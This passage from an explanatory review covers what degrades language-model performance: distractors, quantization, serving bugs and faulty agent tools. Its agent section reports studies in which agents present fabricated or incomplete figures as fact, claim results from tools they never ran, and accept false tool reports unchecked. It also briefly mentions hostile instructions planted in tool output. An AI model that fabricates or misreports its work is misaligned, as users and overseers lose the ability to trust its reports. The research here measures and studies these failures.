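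The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, with instability and the drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions both corrected for chance.

| Model | Clean score (%) | Change in average | Instability | Drop on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
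| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Averages weren't stable everywhere. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on short factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on graduate-level science.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes in performance on each question was zero on average. Noise can't explain this, because the changes in one half of a model's runs predicted those in the other half well (an average correlation of 0.73). A tester therefore can't find one model's weak spots by studying another. Performance was somewhat more likely to change on questions where a model was already unsure, but uncertainty didn't predict whether it would improve or decline.

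Some of the errors were elementary. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 and choose from a list, gpt-5.4 began its answer with "19" both with and without the invented words. Without them, it then worked through the sum, reached 20 and corrected itself, but with them it calculated that 11 + 9 = 19. In another case, the invented words helped. When asked which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, the model chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the invented words and correctly chose E with them.

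These models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Even a little reasoning greatly reduced gpt-5.4's instability, and asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Longer reasoning did harm in *Lost in the Noise* but helps here because invented words give a model nothing to reason about, so it can use the extra steps to check its work. At gpt-5.4's highest reasoning setting, the added text caused almost no calculation errors, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

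### The Intrusion Pathway

A sentence about computers can make a model less sure of the capital of Germany. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traced this effect through five small open models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score. The table shows how different additions to the prompt "The capital of Germany is" changed the score of "Berlin".

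| Text added before the prompt | Change in Berlin's score |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, and *e*^2.3 is about 10, so a fall of 2.3 makes Berlin about ten times less likely relative to any token whose score stays the same. In this example, the longer sentence about computers did nearly as much harm as naming the wrong capital.

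Kukreja and colleagues found that the added sentence left the information the model had retrieved about Germany essentially intact at the position of the word "Germany". The interference occurred at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Each set of attention weights belongs to an attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens and adds it to the model's internal state. Some heads copied material about computers to the final position. Heads that locate answers put little weight on the unrelated text, but a small group, which the researchers call "intrusion heads", attended to it and gave less support to Berlin. Most of that loss came from weaker contributions by the prompt's own words rather than from the sentence about computers directly reducing support for Berlin.

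Kukreja and colleagues tested whether these heads cause errors by blocking about ten of them, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context at the final position. This restored an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four sets of mathematics and document questions. The intervention is stronger evidence that attention causes errors than the correlation Lee and colleagues found between the two.

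The benefit was uneven, though. With eight irrelevant paragraphs, blocking the heads raised Mistral's accuracy from 24% to 58%, compared with 72% in the clean condition. With four paragraphs, it raised Mistral's accuracy only from 40% to 42% and lowered Qwen's from 50% to 46%. For medical questions, blocking restored 63% of the loss according to the main text but 45% according to the appendix. The lower figure would reduce the overall average to about 52%. On simple factual prompts, blocking a larger set of these heads consistently helped in three of the five models.

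The paper also reports a recovery of 97.6%, but this is weaker evidence about the cause. Kukreja and colleagues achieved it by replacing the model's state at the final position, late in the computation, with the state from a run without distractors. That state already contains most of what the clean run computed, so the replacement would repair many kinds of earlier damage. The experiments are good evidence that part of the harm in small models passes through a few heads. They don't show that the same heads matter in much larger models that reason before answering.

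### Distraction in rested people

Irrelevant information can mislead people even when they are rested. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which it made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. In the Michigan State experiment, interruptions led to errors even before participants had lost a night's sleep. A rested schoolchild might make the same mistake as a model that uses Liz's apples.

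A reader can see that a page of random letters is useless and skip it, but a model processes every token. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, about ten tokens, or roughly three invented words, were enough to change some of the answers. A given model also tends to get the same questions wrong each time it sees the same kind of filler, whereas a tired person's lapses can spoil any answer.

Fatigue makes people more distractible. In the closest test of this for a model, Zhang and colleagues put 20 other questions and gpt-5.4's own answers before the new question. These questions and answers produced more instability than invented words, random tokens or web pages did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the format of the added text, which closely resembles the task. Starting a new conversation would remove the effect, so it isn't fatigue.

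## How reduced numerical precision lowers performance

Unlike long inputs and distractors, quantization changes the model itself, by storing its weights in fewer bits. A weight stored in *b* bits can take one of 2^*b* values, which is 65,536 for 16 bits, 256 for 8, 16 for 4 and 4 for 2. Researchers usually treat 16 bits as full precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on much cheaper hardware.

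### Rounding a weight

Suppose a 4-bit format uses 15 of its 16 bit patterns for evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, leaving one unused so that zero is the middle level. The levels are 1/7 apart, or about 0.143, and rounding moves each weight to the nearest level.

| Original weight | Rounded weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.143 | +0.023 |
| −0.53 | −0.571 | −0.041 |
| 0.98 | 1 | +0.020 |

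The file then holds the whole numbers 1, −4 and 7, plus one shared scale factor of 1/7.

A unit in a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. With inputs of 2, 1 and 3, the original weights give 2.65 and the rounded ones give 2.71. The first and third rounding errors raise the sum and the second lowers it, so they partly cancel. The same happens in a real unit, which may add up thousands of products. If the errors are independent and similar in size, the total error over 4,096 products is typically about 64 times a single error (the square root of 4,096) rather than 4,096 times.

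Rare large values cause much larger rounding errors. If a fourth weight in the same group is 7, the 15 levels have to cover the range from −7 to 7, so they are 1 apart. Then 0.12 becomes 0, −0.53 becomes −1 and 0.98 becomes 1. Reducing the large weight to 1 would keep the other weights more accurate, but the model may depend on the large value.

Quantization methods differ mainly in how they limit this damage. Plain rounding works as in the example. GPTQ runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model and chooses roundings that keep each layer's output close to the original. AWQ also uses calibration data, but rescales the weights so that the most important ones lose the least precision. SpQR keeps the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Many methods also give each group of about 128 weights its own scale, so that a large value reduces precision only within its group.

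Models are commonly quantized to 8 or 4 bits. Quantization to 3 bits or fewer is mostly for small devices and research. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, note that model providers widely offer quantized models and that NF4, a 4-bit format, is the default in popular software libraries. Some formats, such as FP8, also round the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes.

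### How the errors spread

The same rounding errors can harm one task more than another. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, looked for the reason by comparing the internal values of quantized models with those of the originals. They treat the original value as the signal and the difference as noise. On a logarithmic scale, the noise that enters at a given layer follows

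signal-to-noise ratio = *M* + *S* − *N*

*M* is the size of the original weights relative to their rounding errors. *S* measures how strongly the layer's inputs align with the original weights, and *N* measures how strongly the inputs align with the errors.

Using fewer bits mainly lowers *M*. Changing the task changes *S* and *N*, but it doesn't change *M*, because the weights and their rounding errors are the same for every input. In 3-bit models, the ratio was lower for grade-school mathematics than for ordinary text or a commonsense test, mainly because *N* was larger. The mathematics inputs made the rounding errors reinforce one another more.

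The noise then travels through the later layers. If *R* is the noise entering a layer relative to the signal, *Q* is the new noise the layer adds, and *G* is the factor by which the layer grows or shrinks what it receives, then the noise leaving the layer is roughly

*G* × *R* + *Q*

Suppose each of 30 layers adds noise worth 1% of the signal and multiplies the noise it inherits by *G*. The total noise is 30% of the signal if *G* is 1, 164% if *G* is 1.1, and less than 10% if *G* is 0.9. In 3-bit versions of Qwen3, most of the noise was inherited from earlier layers. The smaller models amplified it through their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. The larger models also tended to add less noise at each layer.

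The ratio tracks performance well when only the precision changes. When two versions of a model differed only in bit width, the one with the better ratio performed better in 98.3% of pairs. The evidence is weaker for models of different sizes. Agreement was as high as 89% with some ways of averaging the ratio but 48% with another, which is no better than chance, and Zhou and colleagues continued with the methods that worked. They also didn't manipulate the noise to see whether performance changed with it, so their account is plausible, but they haven't yet shown that the noise causes the drop in performance.

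### Degradation and collapse

In an earlier paper from the same group, *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether very coarse rounding causes more of the same damage or a different kind. They mostly studied Llama-3.1-8B as it completed facts such as the capital of a country. When the model went wrong at 4 bits, the right answer had typically slipped a few places but was still among its top five candidates. At 2 bits, the right answer fell thousands of places, and the model produced a period or a word such as "the".

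The researchers call the 4-bit model's failure signal degradation and the 2-bit model's failure computation collapse. The two differ in whether the model's components still work when they receive good input. To test this, the researchers copied the full-precision model's internal state at the end of the subject's name into each quantized model. This made the right answer much more likely in the 4-bit model, so its later layers still worked. The 2-bit model barely responded. Its attention was spread too widely, and more than 30% of the internal switches that turn units on and off were set the wrong way. As a result, its most active units were mostly different from the original model's.

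The collapse also starts in the earliest layers. When the researchers rounded only the first two layers to 2 bits and left the other 30 at full precision, accuracy fell from 100% to 42% on facts that even the 4-bit copy had kept.

Llama recalled 2,116 facts at full precision that it missed at 4 bits. Storing its first two layers in 8 bits recovered 67.9% of these, and amplifying the output of the layer where the model was most confident raised the figure to 75.2%. Similar repairs recovered between 64% and 81% of the lost facts in three other models. At 2 bits, neither protecting selected parts of the model nor applying an advanced correction for rounding error worked. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model needs retraining.

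The repair scores cover only facts that the 4-bit copy had missed, so they don't show whether amplification made the copy get wrong any facts it had previously gotten right. The first part of the repair also needs the original weights, so someone who has only the 4-bit file can't use it.

### Facts, reasoning and common sense

In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B took a broad four-option test of knowledge and a test of grade-school mathematics at each precision.

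| Bits per weight | Knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 51.3 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 24.2 | 1.0 |

At 3 bits, the model lost 37% of its margin over chance on the knowledge test and 82% of its score in mathematics. Errors compound over the steps of a mathematics problem, so the larger loss there doesn't show that reasoning degrades first. If a typical solution takes eight independent steps, the fall in the mathematics score from 56.8% to 10.2% means that accuracy per step fell from about 93% to 75%. This loss of about a fifth is smaller than the loss on single knowledge questions.

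The signal-noise study by Zhou and colleagues compared seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters under four quantization methods, using 11 tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning, with scores corrected for guessing. At 3 bits, common sense held up best in all 25 combinations of model and method. Reasoning suffered more than knowledge in 15 of them and less in the other 10. The method seemed to matter, since plain rounding and AWQ each harmed reasoning more in five of six models, while GPTQ harmed knowledge more in five of seven. But many of these gaps are only a point or two, and the paper's two sets of figures for the same 3-bit Qwen3 models differ by up to 4 points, so it is unclear whether reasoning or knowledge suffers more overall.

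How much performance a model loses to quantization depends heavily on its size. The next table shows how much of its margin over chance each Qwen3 model kept after GPTQ quantization.

| Bits and tests | 0.6B (%) | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) | 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, all tests | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 bits, all tests | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 bits, all tests | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
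| 3 bits, common sense | 55.3 | 70.2 | 85.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| 3 bits, knowledge | 15.5 | 39.0 | 66.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
| 3 bits, reasoning | 20.9 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| 2 bits, all tests | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The choice of quantization method can matter as much as size. At 3 bits, the 8B model kept 37.9% of its margin with plain rounding and 91.2% with SPQR, though SPQR stores some weights at higher precision. A model described as "3-bit" could therefore be nearly intact or close to useless.

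*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) found signs that reasoning suffers more even at 4 bits. The study applied NF4 quantization to four small models, the 2B and 4B versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, with their reasoning modes off. Averaged over eight languages, scores fell by about 7.5 points in chemistry and physics and by about 3.7 in law and psychology. Engineering was an exception, losing only 3.3 points. Soualhi attributes this to the engineering questions mostly testing recall, but that looks like an interpretation made after seeing the result.

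Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers label the tests. The signal-noise study counts a whole multi-subject exam as knowledge, while Soualhi divides a similar exam into subjects that need calculation and subjects that don't. A chemistry question usually needs both a fact and a calculation, so a lower chemistry score doesn't show whether recall or calculation failed. Models may also retain some of the facts they appear to have lost. Mekala and colleagues had models write short biographies, and most of the decline at 4 bits came from responses with no checkable claim. For Llama-3.1 70B, the share of such responses rose from 29% to 52% under NF4.

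### Three values per weight

Each weight in a ternary model is −1, 0 or +1 before scaling. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) converted Qwen3.5-0.8B to this form and retrained it on 72.4 million tokens, a very small amount for a language model. They work for OneBit AI, the company that develops the converted model.

The ternary model scored 23.0% on the four-option knowledge exam, but it answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions, so the score was a poor measure of its knowledge. Malik and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from each model's internal state. The classifier was correct 43.8% of the time with the original model and 26.2% with the ternary one, compared with 25% for guessing. The ternary model had apparently lost the specialist facts, or at least no longer held them in a form that a simple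 classifier could read.

The ternary model retained some of the original's common sense. On the ten tests where it clearly did better than guessing, it kept an average of 77.1% of the original's score, but that figure includes credit for correct guesses. Its margin over the score from guessing or always choosing the most common answer was about 46% of the original's. The study can't show whether lower precision damages factual recall before reasoning, because the original model solved only 4% of the grade-school mathematics problems and so had almost no reasoning ability to lose.

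The damaged model could still learn. After it was trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, its score on that task rose from 61.9% to 89.8%, which is 95.6% of the original model's score after the same training. Malik and colleagues attribute the losses to both the rounding and too little retraining.

### Languages other than English

Quantization usually harms performance more in languages other than English. In *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, Thomas (2026) used GPTQ to quantize two 3-billion-parameter models to 3 bits and measured their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.35 in English, 1.60 in Spanish, 3.49 in Korean and 4.37 in Arabic.

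On a four-option exam, where guessing scores 25% on average, the same model lost 58% of its margin over chance in English and 88% in Korean. Its score fell from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. The drops were similar in size (22.9 and 21.9 points), but the Korean score started closer to chance.

Thomas suggests that the damage comes from calibrating only on English text, which is the usual practice. Adding small corrections trained on each language reversed 70 to 83% of the increase in perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. The corrections recovered much less of the lost accuracy, an average of 28% for Qwen and 17% for Llama.

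Calibration can't be the whole cause. Soualhi used NF4, which needs no calibration text, and the losses were still uneven across languages. The 4B version of Gemma 4 lost 11.4 points in Arabic and 4.3 in English, while the 4B version of Qwen 3.5 lost 2.7 in Arabic, 7.0 in Swahili and nothing in English. Soualhi hypothesizes that models handle some languages through a few very large weights, which coarse rounding distorts most, but didn't test this. The disparity may be smaller in larger models. Thomas cites a study of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that found no extra harm in other languages under milder quantization.

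### Low precision combined with long inputs

Mekala and colleagues tested whether quantized models perform well on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. They compared five models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on about 9,700 examples. The tasks included finding hidden facts in long texts, checking claims about whole novels, and writing biographies and stories.

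With 8-bit methods, the average drop was under one point. With 4-bit methods, it was 1.8 points for AWQ, 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4. The drop was largest when models had to find facts in long inputs, and it grew with input length. At 128,000 tokens, the average drop was as much as 23 points. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up in the numbers that encode each token's position, but they didn't test this.

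The loss in accuracy at finding hidden facts also varied by language. With 8-bit methods, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original in every group of languages. With 4-bit methods, it fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English and by up to 14 points in other widely used languages. The largest drop in less widely used languages was smaller, at 8.4 points, perhaps because the models were less accurate in those languages to begin with.

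These averages depend heavily on one model. Under NF4, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on the multilingual search task, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. The Llama result alone adds almost 12 points to the average loss over five models. Within the Llama family, the larger model did worse under NF4, with the 70B version losing 32 points across all the tasks while the 8B version gained 0.6.

Even at 8 bits, the standard GPTQ recipe noticeably reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B. Mekala and colleagues restored it by switching to a modified recipe, so the finding that 8-bit models are almost unharmed depends partly on careful conversion.

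### Social bias shifts separately

A quantized model can keep its test scores and still behave differently. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about people from different social groups, using texts that did not settle the answer. A higher bias score means a model answered with a stereotype more often. Before quantization, Llama-3.1-8B had a bias score of 3.8 and a knowledge score of 63.1%.

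| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Change in knowledge (points) | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8 bits | −0.2 | 5.9 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | −1.1 | 5.7 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +1.7 | 7.0 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | −20.5 | 13.0 |
| SmoothQuant, 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | −15.6 | 2.3 |

At 8 bits, bias rose by about half while knowledge did not change significantly, so someone who checked only the knowledge score would have missed the rise in bias. In the last row, knowledge fell sharply and bias also fell. SmoothQuant rounds activations as well as weights.

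The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5-14B showed no significant change in either score at 8 bits. Across the models, toxic language became less common and the emotional tone of the output barely changed. A different measure of stereotyping, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, moved slightly toward neutral. Each result comes from a single run, so small changes are weak evidence.

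### Whether the served model is the tested one

Published scores for an open model usually describe the full-precision version. The same model may perform much worse when loaded with a library's default 4-bit setting, as happened with Llama-3.1 70B. With commercial models, users can't check the files, and the software that runs the model can also fail.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) attributes the decline to bugs and states that the company never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted the output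 of several models.

The third fault involved numerical precision. According to an unofficial summary of McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but some of the hardware worked with 32-bit numbers. As a result, different operations could produce different answers about which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. When engineers removed it in August, they exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results.

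Anthropic's tests had not caught the problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so average scores hardly changed. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

A similar episode in spring 2026 had causes other than reduced precision. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep replies short. The API, through which other software calls the model, was unaffected, so a tester using it would have measured a better system than the one Claude Code's users had. Internal tests initially failed to reproduce the complaints, and only a broader set of tests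 linked the instruction about short replies to a 3% drop.

### Injury rather than tiredness

Once engineers fixed these serving faults, the models performed normally again, because their weights had never changed. A quantized model doesn't recover this way, and it is impaired from the first token of a new conversation, so quantization is more like an injury than fatigue.

The order of the losses also differs, with knowledge and reasoning declining most in 3-bit models but least in sleep-deprived people. The ternary model's recovery was also more like rehabilitation after an injury than a night's sleep, because it regained a skill through training.

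## What happens when an agent's tools fail

Suppose a company asks an agent to work out its total revenue from a table of sales. The agent queries the database, and the connection times out. It tries again, and this time the database returns a list of sales in the usual format, but a fault has cut off half the rows. The agent adds up the rows it has and reports revenue of $32,000, when the true figure is $48,750. (Both figures come from a run that Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford describe in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), though that run had no timeout.)

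The timeout is a loud fault, one that comes with an error message. The missing rows are a silent fault, in which a tool returns wrong or incomplete data as if the call had succeeded.

To recover from a failure, an agent first has to notice it and then diagnose it. An error message makes a timeout easy to notice. If rows are missing and there is no error message, the agent has to run a check that nothing prompted, such as counting the rows in the table. Diagnosis matters because a timeout may clear up on a second try, while a denied permission won't. The agent can then try another way to get the figure, such as adding up monthly reports, or say that it could not get it.

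Researchers study these steps by fault injection. They put software between the agent and its tools to alter selected responses, then compare the results with runs in which the tools work.

### Noticing a fault

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. The study ran 1,920 trials of 24 tasks such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. A fifth of the trials had no fault, and the rest had one each: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a silent corruption, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or an item dropped from a list.

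Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a silent one. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when there is a fault, they noticed about 88% of the loud faults and 44% of the silent ones. Agents detected the three loud faults at almost identical rates, although each requires a different response. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues annotated, agents also relied on visible errors to notice their own mistakes.

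Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the files, bookings and other records in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Even two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool lowered the figure to 39.9%, while the other three faults left it between 59% and 61%, which is within ordinary variation. Silent corruption looks nearly harmless here because the measure excludes what the agent told the user.

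Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. However, a judge model used what an agent wrote next to decide whether it had noticed a fault, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. The difference was clear in only one of the three model families, Qwen.

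### Wrong answers from partial data

Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents tell the user after a fault. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. They checked 2,100 runs against known answers and graded each as correct, a fabrication (the agent stated wrong or unsupported values as fact) or an honest failure (it reported that the data was unavailable, or gave no result). The table gives the outcomes for five of the faults.

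| Fault | Correct (%) | Fabrication (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

The rate for partial data is probably an underestimate, because this fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example when the result had only one row.

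To test whether the content of the response caused the fabrications, the researchers kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, fabricated almost as often after a denial (33%) as with partial data (37%), but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a denial.

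"Fabrication" is a misleading word for some of these cases. In the revenue example, the agent got $32,000 by correctly adding up the rows it received, but it treated half the table as the whole. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once. Agents are more likely to have made something up in the 15.3% of permission-denied runs that ended in a fabrication, because there the tool had returned no data to misread.

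The low success rate after a denied permission also depends on a test restriction that stopped agents from changing file permissions. Without it, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

The grades seem fairly reliable. When two judge models sorted 216 runs into the three outcomes, they agreed on 94%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When they sorted the same runs by behavior, such as retrying in a loop or drifting from the goal, they agreed on 67%, with a kappa of 0.58. Both judges and the model that assigned the final grades were Claude models, so they may share some mistakes.

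Kaynar and colleagues found that models fabricated less when they wrote out their reasoning. When the same models acted without it, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs, while correct answers stayed at about 45%. Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice fewer faults may not conflict with this, because Kraishan compared separately trained models and counted only the faults they mentioned. The reasoning models may have noticed others without saying so.

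Instructing agents never to invent values lowered the overall fabrication rate to 13.7%, but when the data was partial, the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that mistakes a partial table for a complete one has no cue that the instruction applies.

### Silent faults in other tests

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four of these were security faults, such as hostile instructions in tool output. On the other eight, agents passed an average of 92% of the scenarios with loud faults, such as timeouts, and 48% of those with silent faults, such as outdated data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion with its year. Three agents presented that figure as current, while the other two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. Retrying failed calls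 automatically raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10, but its score on outdated data went from 4 to 3. Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves and describe the result as a hypothesis.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found the same weakness and a partial remedy. It injected tool faults that were either loud or silent and either temporary or permanent. Most tasks had another route to the answer, and in the rest an agent could succeed by stopping and reporting the problem. The study ran every task with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures. The table shows success rates for two of the nine models.

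| Model and prompt | No fault (%) | Loud, temporary | Loud, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

With the warning, Gemini succeeded about six times as often under temporary silent faults, so it could handle many faults that it missed with the standard prompt. The warning didn't help MiniMax-M2.7, whose success rate stayed at about 9% on the same faults. In Kraishan's experiment, a line asking two Claude models to check each result made no difference either.

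### Success rates with faulty tools

An ideal test would raise the fault rate step by step and measure how far success falls. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defined four fault levels but tested only two: no faults and a medium level at which roughly one tool call in six fails. At the medium level, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% when services limited the number of requests. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst results differ by four runs. The paper's estimates of the overall effect are also inconsistent. One chart shows drops of 7.5% and 10% for the two agent designs, but success with mixed faults was 96.25%, almost the same as the 96.88% reported without faults.

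In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues found much larger drops. On a customer-service test, the average success rate across the 25 model configurations reported fell from 64% with working tools to 42% with faulty ones. Confusing or contradictory user messages lowered it only to 56%. A model wrote the faults using a prompt that the researchers had tuned to make a strong agent fail, so the faults are probably harder to handle than those agents normally meet. The test also compares faults with no faults, rather than comparing several levels of faults.

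Outright failures lowered success most in AgentNoiseBench, and incomplete data did less harm. This is more consistent with the other results than it first appears. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, agents gave correct answers far less often after a denied permission than with partial data, because the denial cut them off from what they needed, but they also gave fewer wrong answers. A success rate treats admitting failure the same as confidently giving a false answer, so it can make obvious faults look worse than hidden ones even when the hidden ones mislead more users.

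In AgentNoiseBench, faults in the middle of a run did more harm than faults near the start or end. If agents wore down as they worked, we might expect late faults to do the most harm, although they also have less remaining work to disrupt.

### What injected faults really test

An agent that relies on false data may not have seen any evidence of the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) checked whether agents had seen such evidence. In one test, an airline's booking system reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. An agent could discover this by looking up the reservation again. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report. It had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the report in only 17 of those runs, saw it only afterward in 27, and never saw it in 57.

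At most 17 of the 101 runs therefore show an agent disregarding evidence it had already seen. In the others, the agent hadn't checked in time, which is a different weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna checked first in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report in one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never checked and accepted it in all 30. Without a cue to look up the reservation, agents looked it up in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115.

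In another test, agents did fail to use evidence they had been shown. He et al. changed the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound date in the same tool result. Agents used the false date in all 149 runs, including those with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

The scoring can also go wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) altered one detail in an agent's first tool call, for example by changing London to Manchester. This raised the error rate of seven older models from 52.4% to 74.5%, as measured by a program that checked each answer against the correct tool output. A panel of three judge models, which had only a task description to check answers against, measured an increase of 2.5 points.

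Gurram also found that agents reported results from tools they had never used, in up to 42.5% of runs for one model. The test software caused much of this. No tool ran in 469 runs by commercial models, whether or not the answer claimed a tool result. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. A model that doesn't use a corrupted tool can also appear robust to faults, because the tool can't mislead it.

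### False information or misplaced trust

A tool fault doesn't reduce the model's capability, because the weights are unchanged and repairing the tool removes the problem. Part of the drop in performance comes from missing information. If a tool returns only half the rows and nothing suggests that any are missing, a model that reasons perfectly will still get the wrong total. The rest of the drop comes from the model trusting a tool it has reason to doubt.

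In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) isolated the second part by using questions that models answer correctly without a tool. Across 14 models, false search results led models to replace the right answer on 56.4% of these questions, and false output from running code did so on 33.5%. In a smaller search test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the figures were between 33% and 40%. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) similarly reports that misleading feedback can make agents perform worse than no feedback, which a lack of information alone can't explain.

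Trusting the tool is often sensible, however. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93% of the arithmetic problems without a tool. Suppose that in ordinary use the code tool returns a wrong number once in 1,000 runs. Ignoring cases where both are wrong, the chance that the tool is right when the two disagree is

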